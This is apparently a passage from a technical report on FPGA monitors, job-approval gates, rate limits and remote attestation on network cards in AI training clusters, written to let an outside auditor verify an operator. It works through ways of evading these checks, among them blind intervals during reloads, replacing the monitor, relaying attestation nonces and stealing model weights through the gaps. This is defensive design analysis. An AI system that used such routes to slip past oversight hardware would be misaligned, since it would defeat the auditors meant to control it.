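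Loading time depends just as much on the circuit that feeds the port. For Coyote v2, Ramhorst and colleagues built a controller that streams the bitstream from the server's memory at about 800 MB/s. They report 19 MB/s for a standard AMD controller. At these rates, a 10 MB bitstream would load in about 12.5 milliseconds with the Coyote v2 controller and half a second with the AMD one.

They then timed three replacements of the entire shell, including the functions loaded in it, with five trials each.

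| Change | Writing only | Including reading the file from disk | Full reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, larger memory pages | 51.6 ms | 536 ms | 55.9 s |
| Network shell replaced by two arithmetic functions without a network | 72.3 ms | 709 ms | 63.0 s |
| Traffic sniffer removed, RDMA network kept | 85.5 ms | 929 ms | 71.4 s |

Full reprogramming took 77 to 104 times as long as Coyote v2's method, partly because the server had to detect the card again and reload its driver. Coyote v2 spent about 90% of its total time reading the bitstream file and copying it, so an operator who puts the bitstream in memory beforehand can cut the time from most of a second to less than a tenth of a second.

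The third change, which removed the packet sniffer, is the closest published case to an operator removing a monitor. The sniffer records packets between the network circuits and the Ethernet block, roughly where the running example has its monitor. Ramhorst and colleagues treat it as a debugging tool and removed it to show how flexible the shell is. The card still had its RDMA network afterwards. Traffic would stop during the write because the network circuits are part of the replaceable shell, but an interruption of about a tenth of a second is easy to mistake for an ordinary network fault.

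Smaller circuits load faster. Ramhorst and colleagues measured an average of 8 ms to swap a congestion-control module in SCENIC. Loading a data-counting function into a Coyote v2 region took 57 ms on average. A load in Rosebud took 756 ms on average over 320 loads, but that includes pausing the unit and starting a small processor inside it.

Fuchs and colleagues used a counter in the FPGA to measure how long a region stayed disconnected during a replacement, which is how long a monitor there would be offline. With AMD's faster controller, they replaced 90% of a large FPGA in 0.5 seconds. The first load after the controlling processor restarted was always much slower, and they couldn't find the cause. An auditor who wants to know how long monitoring is usually interrupted should therefore time several loads, including one straight after a restart.

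### The blind interval

The blind interval is the time during which traffic leaves the card and no working monitor receives a copy. If the example's monitor takes as long to replace as SCENIC's congestion-control module, the amount of data that can pass is

0.008 seconds × 200 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second ÷ 8 = 200 MB.

This is an upper limit for a busy link, equal to about 48,000 full-size packets. It covers only the 8 ms, so a slow reset or a long test before reconnection would add to it. The hashing circuit might also need a larger bitstream than the congestion-control module. The limit would be 1.4 GB at 57 ms and 19 GB at Rosebud's 756 ms.

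A single 200 MB gap is more than enough to steal passwords, encryption keys or a customer's documents, and the operator can choose when it happens. Stealing the 1.3 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about 6,500 gaps. At one reload per second that is less than two hours, so a sensible agreement would limit how often anybody may reload the monitor.

A simple counter outside the region can at least measure how much traffic the monitor missed. Network devices commonly count the bytes passing through each port, and Khazraee and colleagues built such counters into Rosebud's fixed part. If the port's counter showed 150 MB more than the old and new monitors recorded together, the auditor would know that 150 MB went unrecorded, but not what it contained.

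### Three ways to close the gap

The first remedy is to hold the traffic until the new monitor works. This requires a gate in the shell and space to buffer 200 MB of packets. The memory inside the FPGA holds only tens of megabytes, but the V80 card has 32 GB beside it. The packets could also wait in the server. Coyote v2 already makes a function's requests wait when its queue is full. An engineer could probably use the same method here with little extra chip area.

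On a full link, the update leaves the server 8 ms behind because there is no spare capacity to catch up. Machines in a training job wait for one another at every step, so one late card can hold up the whole job. If the operator updated all 1,536 trays of the example Maia cluster at once, the job would lose about 8 ms, but updating them one after another could delay it by 12 seconds in total.

Experiments on other kinds of hardware suggest that holding traffic back during a change loses very little data. *RADICAL* (2026) presents an optical network for AI clusters in which senders hold packets while the network rewires itself. In a ten-minute test with a change every 30 seconds, four servers exchanged 6.4 terabytes and resent one packet. However, the links ran at only 25 Gb/s, and the total was 85.3% of what they could ideally have carried. *The Power of Indirection* (2026), which describes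 a design for electrical switches, gives the general condition that buffers prevent losses if the change finishes before they fill.

A second remedy is to send the traffic through another card with its own monitor. This suits servers that already have two cards with capacity to spare. Otherwise every server needs an extra card and switch port, which is a lot of hardware to cover a gap of 8 ms. The server would probably also have to open new RDMA connections on the second card, because the first card manages the existing ones itself.

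Rosebud applies the same idea inside one chip. It spreads packets over 8 or 16 processing units, and when one is due for replacement, the others take over its share. The framework uses 13.9% of the look-up tables on its FPGA with 8 units and 22.0% with 16, not counting any inspection circuits. The load balancer that distributes the packets can't be replaced this way. It would need a backup copy to take over while the new version loads, and Khazraee and colleagues decided that this would use too much of the chip.

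The third remedy is to keep a second module loaded beside the first, as SCENIC does for congestion control. While one module is active, the other receives the same signals, and it takes over immediately when the software switches to it. The 8 ms load happens beforehand, in a region that isn't in use.

This needs a second region as large as the first. If the monitor's region used 5% of a V80's look-up tables (an illustrative figure), two would use 10%, and SCENIC's basic design leaves 88.5% free. The old and new monitors could also run side by side on live traffic for a few seconds, which would be a better test than any set of prepared packets. Their packet and byte counts should agree exactly, and their hashes should differ only in seconds that contain the new packet format.

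| | Data unrecorded per swap | Chip area | Delay to traffic | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Up to 200 MB | None | None | None |
| Hold the traffic | None | A gate and its control logic | About 8 ms | None |
| Use a second card | None, if its monitor works | None on the first card | Time to move connections | One card and switch port per server |
| Preload a second module | None | A second region of equal size | None | None |

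A second region is the best choice for the running example because the V80 has plenty of room. On a nearly full chip, holding the traffic would be better because it takes less space.

Some updates don't need a new bitstream. Ramhorst and colleagues point out that replacing a stream unit in SCENIC takes its traffic offline, while software on the card's Arm cores can change security rules without interruption. A monitor with adjustable rules would need fewer reloads, but the auditor would also have to check the rules, because a rule to ignore an address can hide traffic as effectively as a new circuit.

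### Keeping other functions away from the monitor

A card that runs a monitor may also run functions for the operator or customers. Logical isolation means a circuit in one region cannot read, change or block what belongs to another region. A region connects to the rest of the system only through interfaces in the static part of the chip, as Zeitouni and colleagues describe, so the strength of the isolation depends on the design of those interfaces.

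Coyote v2 is designed on the assumption that any function in a region may misbehave. Each region has its own memory management unit, a circuit that translates the function's memory addresses and confines it to its own memory. Without this unit, a neighbouring function could overwrite the monitor's records before they reached the drive. Each region also has a limited number of credits for data requests. A function that requests data but never collects it runs out of credits and blocks only itself, so it can't stop the monitor from saving its records.

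Some designs let regions exchange data directly. Awan and Aliyeva (2021), in *Towards Hardware Support for FPGA Resource Elasticity*, propose a switch between regions that blocks requests outside permitted connections. Software can change the permissions, so whoever controls them can connect a hostile function to the monitor.

The published tests mostly measure how fairly bandwidth is shared. SCENIC divided its bandwidth equally among up to four data flows in separate units, and Coyote v2 did the same for several encryption circuits. Neither test included an attempt to break out of a region. Logical isolation also doesn't prevent electrical interference through the shared power supply.

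A neighbouring circuit could do the most damage by using the chip's internal configuration port to rewrite the monitor. AWS guards against this by rejecting customer designs that contain the components for that port or the debug port. An operator who runs a monitor on a shared card would need the same rule, and would have to apply it to the operator's own functions too.

### The shell beneath the monitor

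Isolating regions from each other does not protect a monitor from the shell. *FOS* (2020) compares the shell to the kernel of an operating system. A monitor cannot defend itself against a hostile shell, just as an ordinary program cannot defend itself against a hostile kernel. Anyone who controls the shell can cut the monitor off from its packets by altering the packet rules, as described earlier, or by leaving the region's enable signal off after a load.

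Software on the server sets the filter for Coyote v2's sniffer and starts and stops its recording, so an operator can switch the sniffer off without loading anything. This is convenient for debugging, but a monitor for an auditor should have no stop command, or should at least record every use of one.

An engineer could also build the monitor into the shell. It would then be part of the shell's measurement, and nobody could replace it separately. But correcting it would mean reloading the whole shell, which would interrupt the traffic. Reloading the shell took 52 to 86 ms in Coyote v2, compared with 8 ms for SCENIC's module. The auditor would also have to examine a new shell every time the operator changed the network circuits. With the monitor in a region, the shell can stay the same while the monitor changes. New versions also take less time to build, since compiling only a function in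 Coyote v2 is 15–20% faster than compiling the shell with it.

The static layer, which stays in place during partial reconfiguration, is the hardest part to change unnoticed because replacing it requires full reprogramming, which took about a minute in the Coyote v2 tests. A plain byte counter would suit this layer because it rarely needs correction. The more complicated hashing circuit could go in a reconfigurable region, and the auditor could compare the two totals. Coyote v2 doesn't currently support this arrangement, so an engineer would have to redesign its minimal static layer to put a counter beside the Ethernet block.

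### Who should control the configuration path

In Coyote v2, a program on the server can replace a region or the whole shell with a single command that names the new file. SCENIC offers a similar command for its stream units. Such commands make sense in a research cluster, but they're a serious flaw in the running example, because an intruder who took over the server could use them to replace the monitor.

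The first correction is therefore to remove the server's access to the configuration port. Fuchs and colleagues built a system for physics experiments that could serve as a model. At power-up, each FPGA loads a small fixed design from its own memory chip. The design contains a link to a second chip, a controller for the configuration port and the isolating circuits. A processor on the second chip then loads everything else. Fuchs and colleagues expect the fixed design to need few updates because it doesn't depend on the application. That would also make it easier for an auditor to examine the design once and leave it alone.

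Someone still has to control that processor. If only the operator controls it, repairs are quick, but the auditor can only discover a replacement afterwards. If only the auditor controls it, the operator can't secretly remove the monitor. But operators are unlikely to accept this arrangement, because it lets an outsider load any circuit, including one that copies or stops traffic, into a card that carries all of the server's traffic.

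Joint control seems better. The loader would accept a new shell or monitor only if both parties had signed it, and if they disagreed, the old monitor would keep running. An urgent repair would have to wait for the slower party, although the operator could disconnect the server in the meantime. AWS already separates some of these roles. Customers write their own designs and start the loading, while Amazon checks the designs and signs the results. But Amazon also owns the hardware and the shell, so its customers have to trust it. A loader for two parties who distrust each other would still have to be developed.

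The parties would also have to block any other way of loading a design, because the chip's built-in check doesn't require a second signature. They would need to disable the debug port and protect the start-up memory before they could rely on joint control.

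## Functions that intervene: job approval, rate limits and cut-offs

The monitor in the running example works on a copy of the traffic, so it can fail without disturbing the server. A function that approves jobs, slows traffic or cuts a connection has to sit in the traffic path, where its errors can stop work. Cloud companies already run FPGAs there for their own networking and storage, but the job-approval gate and the firewall described below are laboratory prototypes.

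### Why acting needs stronger guarantees than observing

When a monitor raises a false alarm, someone has to investigate it, but a gate's false alarm immediately blocks legitimate work. Suppose a filter on the example's card wrongly drops one packet in a billion. At about 6 million full-size packets a second, a busy card would lose a packet roughly every three minutes, and 1,536 busy cards would together lose about nine a second. The senders can resend lost packets, but a filter that cut the connection at every alarm would make the cluster useless for training.

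Silent failures also do more harm in a gate than in a monitor. An auditor can still find the gap left by a failed monitor using the network port's own counter. But if a gate fails by letting everything through, the harm may be complete before anyone notices, and nobody can recall model weights that have left the data centre.

The damage depends on the kind of intervention. A rate limit set too low slows work down, while a cut-off stops it. A job-approval gate blocks every job that has not been approved, even if the approving party is just late.

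### WADJET: a gate that releases only approved jobs

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate for an accelerator's control interface. Software normally starts a job by writing to a few registers, the small storage cells that control the hardware. It writes the memory addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes, and finally a start bit. The accelerator runs whatever the registers contain, so faulty or compromised software can change an address or resend an old job.

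In WADJET, a separate authority makes the decision. It shares a secret key with the gate and, in the prototype, is a second circuit board. The processor can reach the accelerator's registers only through the gate, and each job goes through six steps.

1. The authority writes out the complete job, which consists of 12 register writes, and gives it a sequence number. It encrypts the job and computes an authentication tag that covers both the job and the number.
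2. The untrusted processor copies the sealed job into the gate and requests a start. From then on, the gate ignores attempts to change the job.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a quarantine buffer and checks the tag. If anybody has altered the job, the tag doesn't match and the gate discards it.
4. The gate compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted so far, and rejects the job unless the new number is higher.
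5. The gate stores the new number, which uses up the approval.
6. The gate writes the 12 values to the accelerator's registers one by one, with the start bit last.

The gate uses up the approval before it writes anything because a fault halfway through would otherwise leave an approval that software could use again. It checks the whole job first because valid pieces can add up to an invalid job. El-Hadedy showed this in a software model by delivering the first part of one approved job and the rest of another. When the model checked each write separately, the accelerator started an unapproved job in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. In the other 3,000, the mixture happened to equal an approved job. When the model checked whole jobs, it released none of the mixtures.

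The hardware test ran on a Zynq-7020, a small embedded chip that combines a processor with FPGA logic. It used a 30-layer language model that needs 210 jobs per pass. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. El-Hadedy also submitted 12,600 altered jobs and 2,100 repeated ones, and the gate released none of them. After each rejection, the gate accepted a new approved job, so rejected jobs did not block later approved ones. These results come from the gate's own status register, because the processor cannot read the accelerator's registers. A formal proof on the gate's source code supports them, but it does not cover the cipher or the finished bitstream.

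A sealed job took about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 for an unprotected one. The extra 10 microseconds equal 0.5–1.4% of the accelerator's running time per job. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority takes to seal and deliver a job. The gate uses 3,965 look-up tables, which would be less than 0.2% of those on a V80.

Such a gate therefore takes up little enough chip area to use in a data centre, but it would have too many jobs to approve. The test jobs ran for roughly one or two milliseconds each. If each accelerator ran one job per millisecond, a cluster of 6,144 would need about 6 million approvals a second. A practical version would have to approve larger units, such as a whole program. It would also need a different interface, since WADJET handles jobs that consist of a short list of register writes. El-Hadedy describes another design, ccAI, whose setup is closer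 to that of a data-centre server. It checks every packet between the server and an unmodified accelerator, with a reported slowdown of up to 5.67%, but it passes packets on one at a time and doesn't hold back a whole job.

WADJET approves addresses and sizes, but not the data stored there. Software could place a forbidden model's weights at an approved address, and the gate would still release the job. To control which model runs, an auditor would also need a check on the contents of memory.

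The guarantee depends on trusted control of the gate's key, reset and configuration. On the Zynq chip, software on the processor can reset or reconfigure the FPGA logic, and a reset erases the key and the record of used approvals. El-Hadedy therefore says a product must put these controls under protected software, which the prototype doesn't do. In a data centre, it would help if the operator and auditor jointly controlled the configuration path, but they would also have to agree on who holds the key. The authority and the gate share that key, so an auditor who needs proof of who approved a job would also have to ask for a signature.

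### SCENIC's firewall and the use of rate limits

SCENIC includes a firewall against incast, in which many machines send to one receiver at once and overwhelm it. A circuit in a stream unit counts traffic at full speed and groups it by the sender's subnet, which indicates the part of the data centre it came from. A timer regularly interrupts an Arm core, which reads the counts, decides which traffic to slow down and adjusts a rate limiter in the stream unit. Ramhorst and colleagues divided the work between the circuit and the core because processors cannot track connections at 100 Gb/s and above, while a policy built entirely in logic is hard to change.

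The firewall can react only when the timer fires. If the core checked the counts once a millisecond, a surge at 200 Gb/s could deliver 25 MB before the limit changed. Ramhorst and colleagues present the firewall as a demonstration, and their evaluation includes no figures for its reaction time or its mistakes.

A permanent limit avoids the delay and could help protect model weights. Suppose each server may send only 10 Mb/s to the outside world. At the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues estimate, a server could still stream about 6,000 tokens a second to users, but it would take 12 days to send 1.3 terabytes of weights. However, a thief who controlled all 1,536 servers could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 12 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the cluster's total, which is easier to enforce on the outside links than on the network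 cards.

Keeping the policy in software makes it easy to adjust, but anyone who controls the Arm cores can raise the limit without loading a new bitstream. If the auditor relies on the limit, changing it should require the same approval as a new circuit. The designer also has to decide what happens if the Arm software crashes. A watchdog timer, which triggers when software stops sending regular signals, could switch the limiter to a fixed, low rate.

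### Blocking or passing traffic when the device fails

A device fails closed if it blocks traffic when it stops working, and fails open if it lets traffic through. WADJET fails closed after a reset, because the gate rejects every job until trusted software has loaded and locked a new key.

Failing closed can waste a lot of computing time during a training run, because one blocked card can stop the whole job. Stopping 6,144 accelerators for an hour wastes 6,144 accelerator-hours. If the job crashes instead of waiting, it also loses the work done since its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, that loss averages 15 minutes of work, or another 1,536 accelerator-hours.

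Failing open doesn't interrupt the training run, but the weights in the earlier example could leave in under a minute, and an attacker who can crash the card doesn't need to defeat the gate. If the card fails closed instead, an attacker who wants to sabotage the cluster can halt it by crashing that one card.

A failed FPGA can also affect the machines around it. An earlier Microsoft system linked the FPGAs in each rack through a separate network. According to *Cloud Scale Acceleration Architecture*, which presents the system's successor, failures required complicated rerouting through neighbouring machines. This reduced performance, and some patterns of failure cut machines off.

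The best choice depends on the function and its place.

| Function | Sensible behaviour on failure | Cost to a training run | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that counts and hashes | Pass traffic and record the gap | None | Traffic without a record |
| Rate limit between machines | Fall back to a fixed rate | Slower steps | Misuse below that rate |
| Cut-off on an outside link | Block | Little, if the job's data are inside | Data leaving by other routes |
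| Job approval | Finish the current job and refuse new ones | The run stops | Harm from the current job |

Blocking traffic on the cluster's outside links looks like the best trade-off, because a training job's intermediate results stay inside the cluster. The block mainly affects users, who lose access to models running there. Blocking traffic between accelerators is much harder to justify until somebody has measured how often a gate placed there fails in a real cluster.

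The choice between failing open and failing closed also matters during planned reloads. In the 8-millisecond blind interval, a gate that fails open gives no protection, while one that fails closed causes a short delay if buffers can hold the traffic. Preloading a second module avoids both problems, but a gate stores state that a simple byte counter doesn't. If a new copy of WADJET started with the old key and an empty record of used approvals, it would accept old jobs again. The new copy must either take over the record or receive a fresh key, in which case the authority has to reseal all waiting jobs.

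### Accidental faults in the configuration memory

Cosmic rays and particles from a chip's packaging occasionally flip a bit in its memory. In a processor, a flip usually damages data or an instruction. In most data-centre FPGAs, the memory also defines the circuits, so a flip can reroute a wire or change a look-up table. Such a flip could make WADJET's tag check always succeed.

*The Impact of Terrestrial Radiation on FPGAs in Data Centers* (Keller and Wirthlin, 2021) estimates that 100,000 FPGAs in Denver would have a flip in configuration memory every half-hour on average. Silent data corruption, in which the chip keeps running but produces wrong results, would occur every 0.5 to 11 days. For 1,536 cards in the same place, that is a flip about every 33 hours and a silent corruption between once a month and once every two years. Most flips therefore don't cause silent corruption, but it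 was still the most common kind of failure. Keller said in DCD's *Understanding how terrestrial radiation impacts FPGAs at scale* that a design can also stall without the system detecting it.

The memory blocks that hold a circuit's working data need protection too. *Single-Event Characterization of a Stratix 10 FPGA Using Neutron Irradiation* (Keller and Wirthlin, 2019) estimates that these blocks in Intel's chip would have 7.1 bit flips per megabit per billion hours in New York City, compared with 3.2 for configuration memory. A firewall that kept its rules in these blocks could lose a rule even if its circuits remained intact.

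Scrubbing restores configuration memory to a known-good state while the chip runs. *A Survey of FPGA-Based Robotic Computing* (2020) distinguishes two methods. Blind scrubbing rewrites every frame on a schedule without looking for errors. It is simple and can repair any number of bit flips, but an error during writing can damage an intact frame. Readback scrubbing checks the frames and rewrites only the faulty ones. A controller can also use error-correcting codes to correct flips without a stored copy, although *Intermodular Configuration Scrubbing of On-detector FPGAs for the ARICH at Belle II* (2020) notes that Xilinx's version can correct only a few per frame.

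Altera, which makes the Stratix chips, says its FPGAs check their configuration continuously and that those built on 28-nanometre and newer processes can also correct errors in it. The company reports that each chip averages hundreds of years between interruptions. At 300 years per chip, a group of 1,536 cards would have an interruption about every ten weeks.

Scrubbing takes time to find a fault. If a flip jammed a gate open for a tenth of a second, 2.5 GB could pass on a full link. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) explains that designers therefore usually combine scrubbing with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit run side by side and a voter takes the majority result, so one faulty copy does not change the output. Scrubbing is still necessary because flips can accumulate until two copies are faulty and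 outvote the third.

Three copies of WADJET's gate would take up about 0.5% of a V80, plus the voters. Running two copies and comparing their outputs would take up less space. A mismatch reveals a fault but not which copy is wrong, so the device can only fail open or closed until scrubbing repairs the fault. Two copies are probably enough for a monitor that only observes, since the card can mark the affected records as unreliable.

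The repair circuit, or scrubber, is also a security risk because it can rewrite the chip's configuration. Anyone who replaces the known-good copy can use the scrubber to install a different gate. The copy also has to change whenever the parties approve a new monitor, or the scrubber might treat the new circuit as damage. Large operators already maintain such copies remotely. Slides from a Microsoft keynote at the 2015 H2RC workshop list continuous reporting of soft errors (the flips described here) and in-place updates of the "golden image", the known-good copy. An auditor would have to protect that image as carefully as the monitor's bitstream.

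### What carries over from nuclear safety systems

Nuclear regulators have already considered how FPGAs should behave when they control safety equipment. *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010, gives reviewers non-binding advice. CENELEC's *EN 62566* (2014), the European version of the international standard IEC 62566, covers the development of FPGA designs for the most important safety functions. IEC (2020) added a standard for less important ones. A data centre could grade its functions in the same way, with strict requirements for cut-offs and lighter ones for byte counters.

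Several of the nuclear demands would suit a cluster.

- No single failure may remove the protection, even while one component is out of service. A cluster could meet this demand with a second cut-off on each outside link. The two should have different designs, because identical copies share the same bugs.
- Equipment connected to the FPGA must stay in a safe state while the chip loads its configuration. For a cut-off, this means that the link stays blocked until the gate is ready.
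- The design should define what a circuit does in every possible state, including states that it should never enter. Otherwise a flipped bit can leave it stuck.
- Engineers must check that the design tools have kept the duplicated circuits. The NRC guidelines report projects in which tools "optimised" redundancy away, and EN 62566 has a clause on the problem.
- Safety signals must override less important ones. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, recommends FPGAs for this "priority logic". In a cluster, a cut-off command would outrank the operator's ordinary network software.
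- Diagnostics and other support functions should be unable to send signals into the safety function. The IAEA suggests separating them within the chip or moving them to another one.

The nuclear industry usually guards against tampering by restricting changes to the chip, which suits data centres less well. Arndt (2015), in *Technical guidance for the review of field programmable gate arrays*, notes that many types of FPGA cannot be reprogrammed in the field, which helps to make them secure. The IAEA suggests chips that accept only one configuration, or systems that require physical access for changes. Either would rule out the remote updates that make FPGAs useful in a large cluster. A compromise would be to put a very simple cut-off in a one-time-programmable chip and the complicated detection circuits in an FPGA that the parties can correct.

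Deciding when to intervene is also easier in a reactor. A reactor protection system can compare pressure or neutron flux with a set limit, but a gate has no comparable measurement to show that a training job is dangerous. Nuclear-grade engineering can ensure that a cut-off follows its rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

The nuclear guidance also assumes that the plant's own staff want the protection to work. For example, the NRC guidelines suggest that only trusted personnel should have access to an FPGA's debug connector. In a data centre, the people with that access work for the operator, whom the auditor may have no reason to trust.

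## Proving which device is running which design

A loader that needs two signatures stops either party from replacing the monitor on its own, but an auditor in another city still can't tell what a particular card contains. Remote attestation is meant to solve this by having the card send a freshly signed statement of its identity and measurements. Altera sells FPGAs that can do this, while the other FPGA designs compared here come from research. *SoK*, a survey of protected computing on chips that combine processors with FPGA logic, found only 27 practical studies from 2019 to 2024. Of the 24 that it sorted by feature, six included attestation.

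### From the factory key to the signed report

The following sequence combines steps from several designs and applies them to the running example. It is hypothetical for the V80 card.

1. The maker gives the chip an identity. It stores a secret key that no other chip has, or builds in a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a unique value from tiny manufacturing differences. It also signs a certificate for the chip's public key. The auditor notes which certificate belongs to which card when the card is installed, a step called enrolment.
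2. The chip starts from code that nobody can change. Altera's Agilex chips begin with fixed read-only memory, which verifies the firmware of a security processor. The firmware then authenticates the FPGA design, as Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* explains.
3. The chip measures the firmware and the shell. It has to hash each of them before it starts, because a hostile program that was already running could supply a false hash of itself.
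4. The loader measures each partial bitstream. It hashes the monitor's bitstream on the way to the configuration port and stores the hash with the number of the region. If it hashed a file in the server's memory and then read the file again for loading, software on the server could exchange the file in between.
5. The auditor sends a nonce, for example 128 random bits.
6. The chip signs a report. The report contains the chip's identity, the nonce, and the hashes of the firmware, the shell, the monitor and anything loaded in other regions.
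7. The auditor compares the report with the expected values. The certificate has to belong to the enrolled card, the signature and nonce have to be right, and every hash has to be on the auditor's list.

The loader should hash the bitstream after decrypting it. If each of the 1,536 cards had its own encryption key, hashing the encrypted bitstream would produce 1,536 different measurements for the same monitor. The software on the V80's Arm cores also needs to be measured, because it collects the monitor's records.

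For an Altera chip, the design software can generate the list of expected values from the finished bitstream, according to Intel's *Platform Attestation*. (Altera was long part of Intel, which published much of its documentation.) NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* describes the lists that NVIDIA provides for its own network cards and DPUs. The example's monitor has no such vendor list, and a list supplied by the operator would prove only that the card runs what the operator says it runs, so the auditor has to compute the expected hash from a bitstream it has examined.

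Updates complicate the comparison. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* covers server systems in which separate security chips measure several components, including an FPGA. Two switch chips in these systems normally run the same firmware but can differ briefly during an update. An auditor of 1,536 cards would likewise have to accept both the old and the new monitor for a limited time.

Attestation can also reveal a hostile design that a signature check at start-up would accept. Altera describes authentication as approving an image before it runs, whereas in attestation the running system has to prove what it is. If the operator held the signing key and signed a hostile shell, the shell would start normally, but its hash would appear in the attestation report, and the auditor could reject it.

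### Which check catches which deception

Suppose the auditor has enrolled card 417 and expects a specific hash for the monitor. The operator could try to deceive the auditor in several ways.

| What the auditor receives | Certificate and signature | Measurements | Nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report from card 417 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Report from a spare card with the right designs | Fails: genuine chip, but not card 417 | Correct | Correct |
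| Report from a program that imitates the card | Fails: no certified key | Correct | Correct |
| Report from card 417 with an altered monitor | Correct | Fails: unknown hash | Correct |
| Yesterday's report from card 417 | Correct | Correct | Fails: old number |

An operator running an altered monitor might edit the report to insert the expected hash. The signature would then no longer match the contents, and only card 417 can make a new one. Putting today's nonce into yesterday's report fails for the same reason.

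These checks identify the chip but not its location. The operator could move card 417 to a bench, put another card in the server and forward each nonce to the bench, and every check would still pass. To make this harder, the chip could certify a key for the monitor in the same report, and the monitor could sign its traffic records with that key. The auditor would then have the server send a packet containing a fresh random number and check that the packet's hash went into the next signed record. The operator could still send the test packet through card 417 and everything else through the other card, so someone would also have to inspect the cables or compare the monitor's traffic totals with the switch's.

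### A security processor inside the chip

Altera builds the attesting component into the FPGA's silicon. Intel's *Hardware Root of Trust* describes this component, the Secure Device Manager, as a small computer inside the chip that controls start-up and configuration, stores keys, and runs firmware that Altera develops and signs. According to Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025), it gives an outside verifier certificates of its identity and signed measurements of the loaded bitstream. For the Agilex 7 family, the verifier first enrols the device, and the chip creates certificates for its identity and firmware. Later the verifier collects these certificates and an alias certificate, then requests the measurements. According to Altera's *Security*, the Agilex 5 chips have a PUF and use the industry standards DICE and SPDM, so an auditor would not need its own protocol.

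The scheme suits a monitor well because the measuring component does not depend on the server or the shell. However, the auditor has to trust Altera's hardware, firmware and protection of the signing keys. Intel presents attestation as a service for operators who want to check their own FPGAs. An outside auditor could use the same cryptography, but it would have to enrol the cards itself or through someone it trusts.

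The design software packs the manager's firmware into the configuration bitstream, so a different version of the software can bring different firmware. The auditor therefore has to check the firmware's hash as well, because the operator might otherwise choose an older signed version with a known fault. The manager's capabilities differ between chip families, so a buyer should confirm that the chosen chip reports each partial bitstream separately. A measurement of the start-up design alone wouldn't reveal a new monitor.

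### Salus: a processor enclave that checks the FPGA

Many cloud FPGAs have no security processor that can attest a customer's design. *Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the server's processor instead. Modern server processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Processor makers already offer remote attestation for enclaves, and Salus extends it to the FPGA.

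1. The designer adds a small checking circuit to the FPGA function and leaves an empty place in it for a secret key. The designer also computes a hash of the bitstream.
2. The customer attests the enclave and sends it the expected hash.
3. The enclave requests the FPGA's device key from the manufacturer, whose server attests the enclave before releasing the key.
4. The enclave compares the bitstream with the expected hash, writes a new random key into the empty place and encrypts the result with the device key. It edits the finished bitstream directly, which avoids a slow recompilation.
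5. The shell passes the encrypted file to the FPGA, which decrypts it in fixed circuits that the shell cannot reach.
6. The enclave sends a nonce N to the checking circuit, which replies with an authentication code computed from N + 1, the chip's identity number and the secret key. A correct reply shows that the circuit holds the key.

The customer gets the enclave's signed report only after step 6, so one report covers both the processor and the FPGA.

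The reply in step 6 comes from a small part of the region, so Salus also has to show that the rest is intact. Zou and colleagues rely on a partial bitstream overwriting every cell in its region, including cells that the new function doesn't use. An attacker who loaded a different function would therefore erase the checking circuit and its key. The attacker also can't change the function while keeping the key, because the file is encrypted. If the key is still there, the whole design must have loaded as one piece.

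This argument holds only if the shell cannot read the configuration memory back, because otherwise it could copy the key. Zou and colleagues assume that the FPGA vendor will supply a loading circuit that does not allow readback. They also trust the manufacturer, the enclave and the developer's design, and exclude attacks through physical side effects such as power use.

Trusting the enclave is a large assumption when the operator owns the server. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) point to hundreds of known security bugs in enclave technologies and calculate that one of them, Intel's TDX, depends on 19 MB of trusted code. They conclude that the trusted part should be a small circuit on the network card.

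Salus encrypts the customer's data to protect it from a hostile shell, but encryption can't make the shell deliver packets to a monitor. This limitation matters more for a monitor than for Salus's intended use, and an auditor would have to attest the shell separately.

Zou and colleagues also leave run-time replacement to later work. An operator could keep the encrypted file from step 5, load another function, and then reload the file. This would restore the old key, and the device would pass the next challenge.

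The prototype took 18.1 seconds to start a function securely, which Zou and colleagues consider reasonable compared with starting a virtual machine. Much of the work happens before the function is loaded, so the old monitor could keep running until then. Salus currently supports only one reconfigurable region. A card with a monitor and other functions in separate regions would need a checking circuit in each.

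### Self-attestation and a verifier on the user's side

In 2019, Vliegen and colleagues proposed self-attestation, in which a circuit loaded into the FPGA checks the FPGA's whole configuration, including the part that defines the circuit itself. This doesn't require a dedicated security module, so an ordinary FPGA could do it.

Such a circuit has to read the configuration memory and compute an authentication code over its contents and the auditor's nonce. The comparison has to leave out values that change during normal operation, such as the monitor's byte total. This method measures what is in the chip now, so it can reveal a bitstream that arrived by an unexpected path, which a hash taken during loading can't do.

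A hostile circuit could defeat self-attestation by storing a copy of the correct configuration and computing the code from it. To prevent this, either the chip must have no free memory for a copy, or the calculation must need a secret that the hostile circuit can't obtain. It is reasonable to assume that some small devices have no free memory, but the V80 has 32 GB beside the FPGA. Self-attestation on such a card therefore depends on the secret, and the operator, who controls the loading, must have no way to extract it or use it in another circuit.

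Self-attestation also conflicts with Salus because it has to read the chip's configuration memory, and Salus needs that reading disabled to protect its key. A designer who wants both would have to restrict reading to one trusted circuit.

In *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM*, Mao and Chang (2025) move part of the checking to the user's own computer. They use a virtual trusted platform module (TPM), a software version of a standard security component that stores measurements. Their prototype runs on an AMD chip that combines Arm cores with FPGA logic. Protected software on the cores sends the measurements to the virtual TPM, which also records each time the user loads or runs a circuit.

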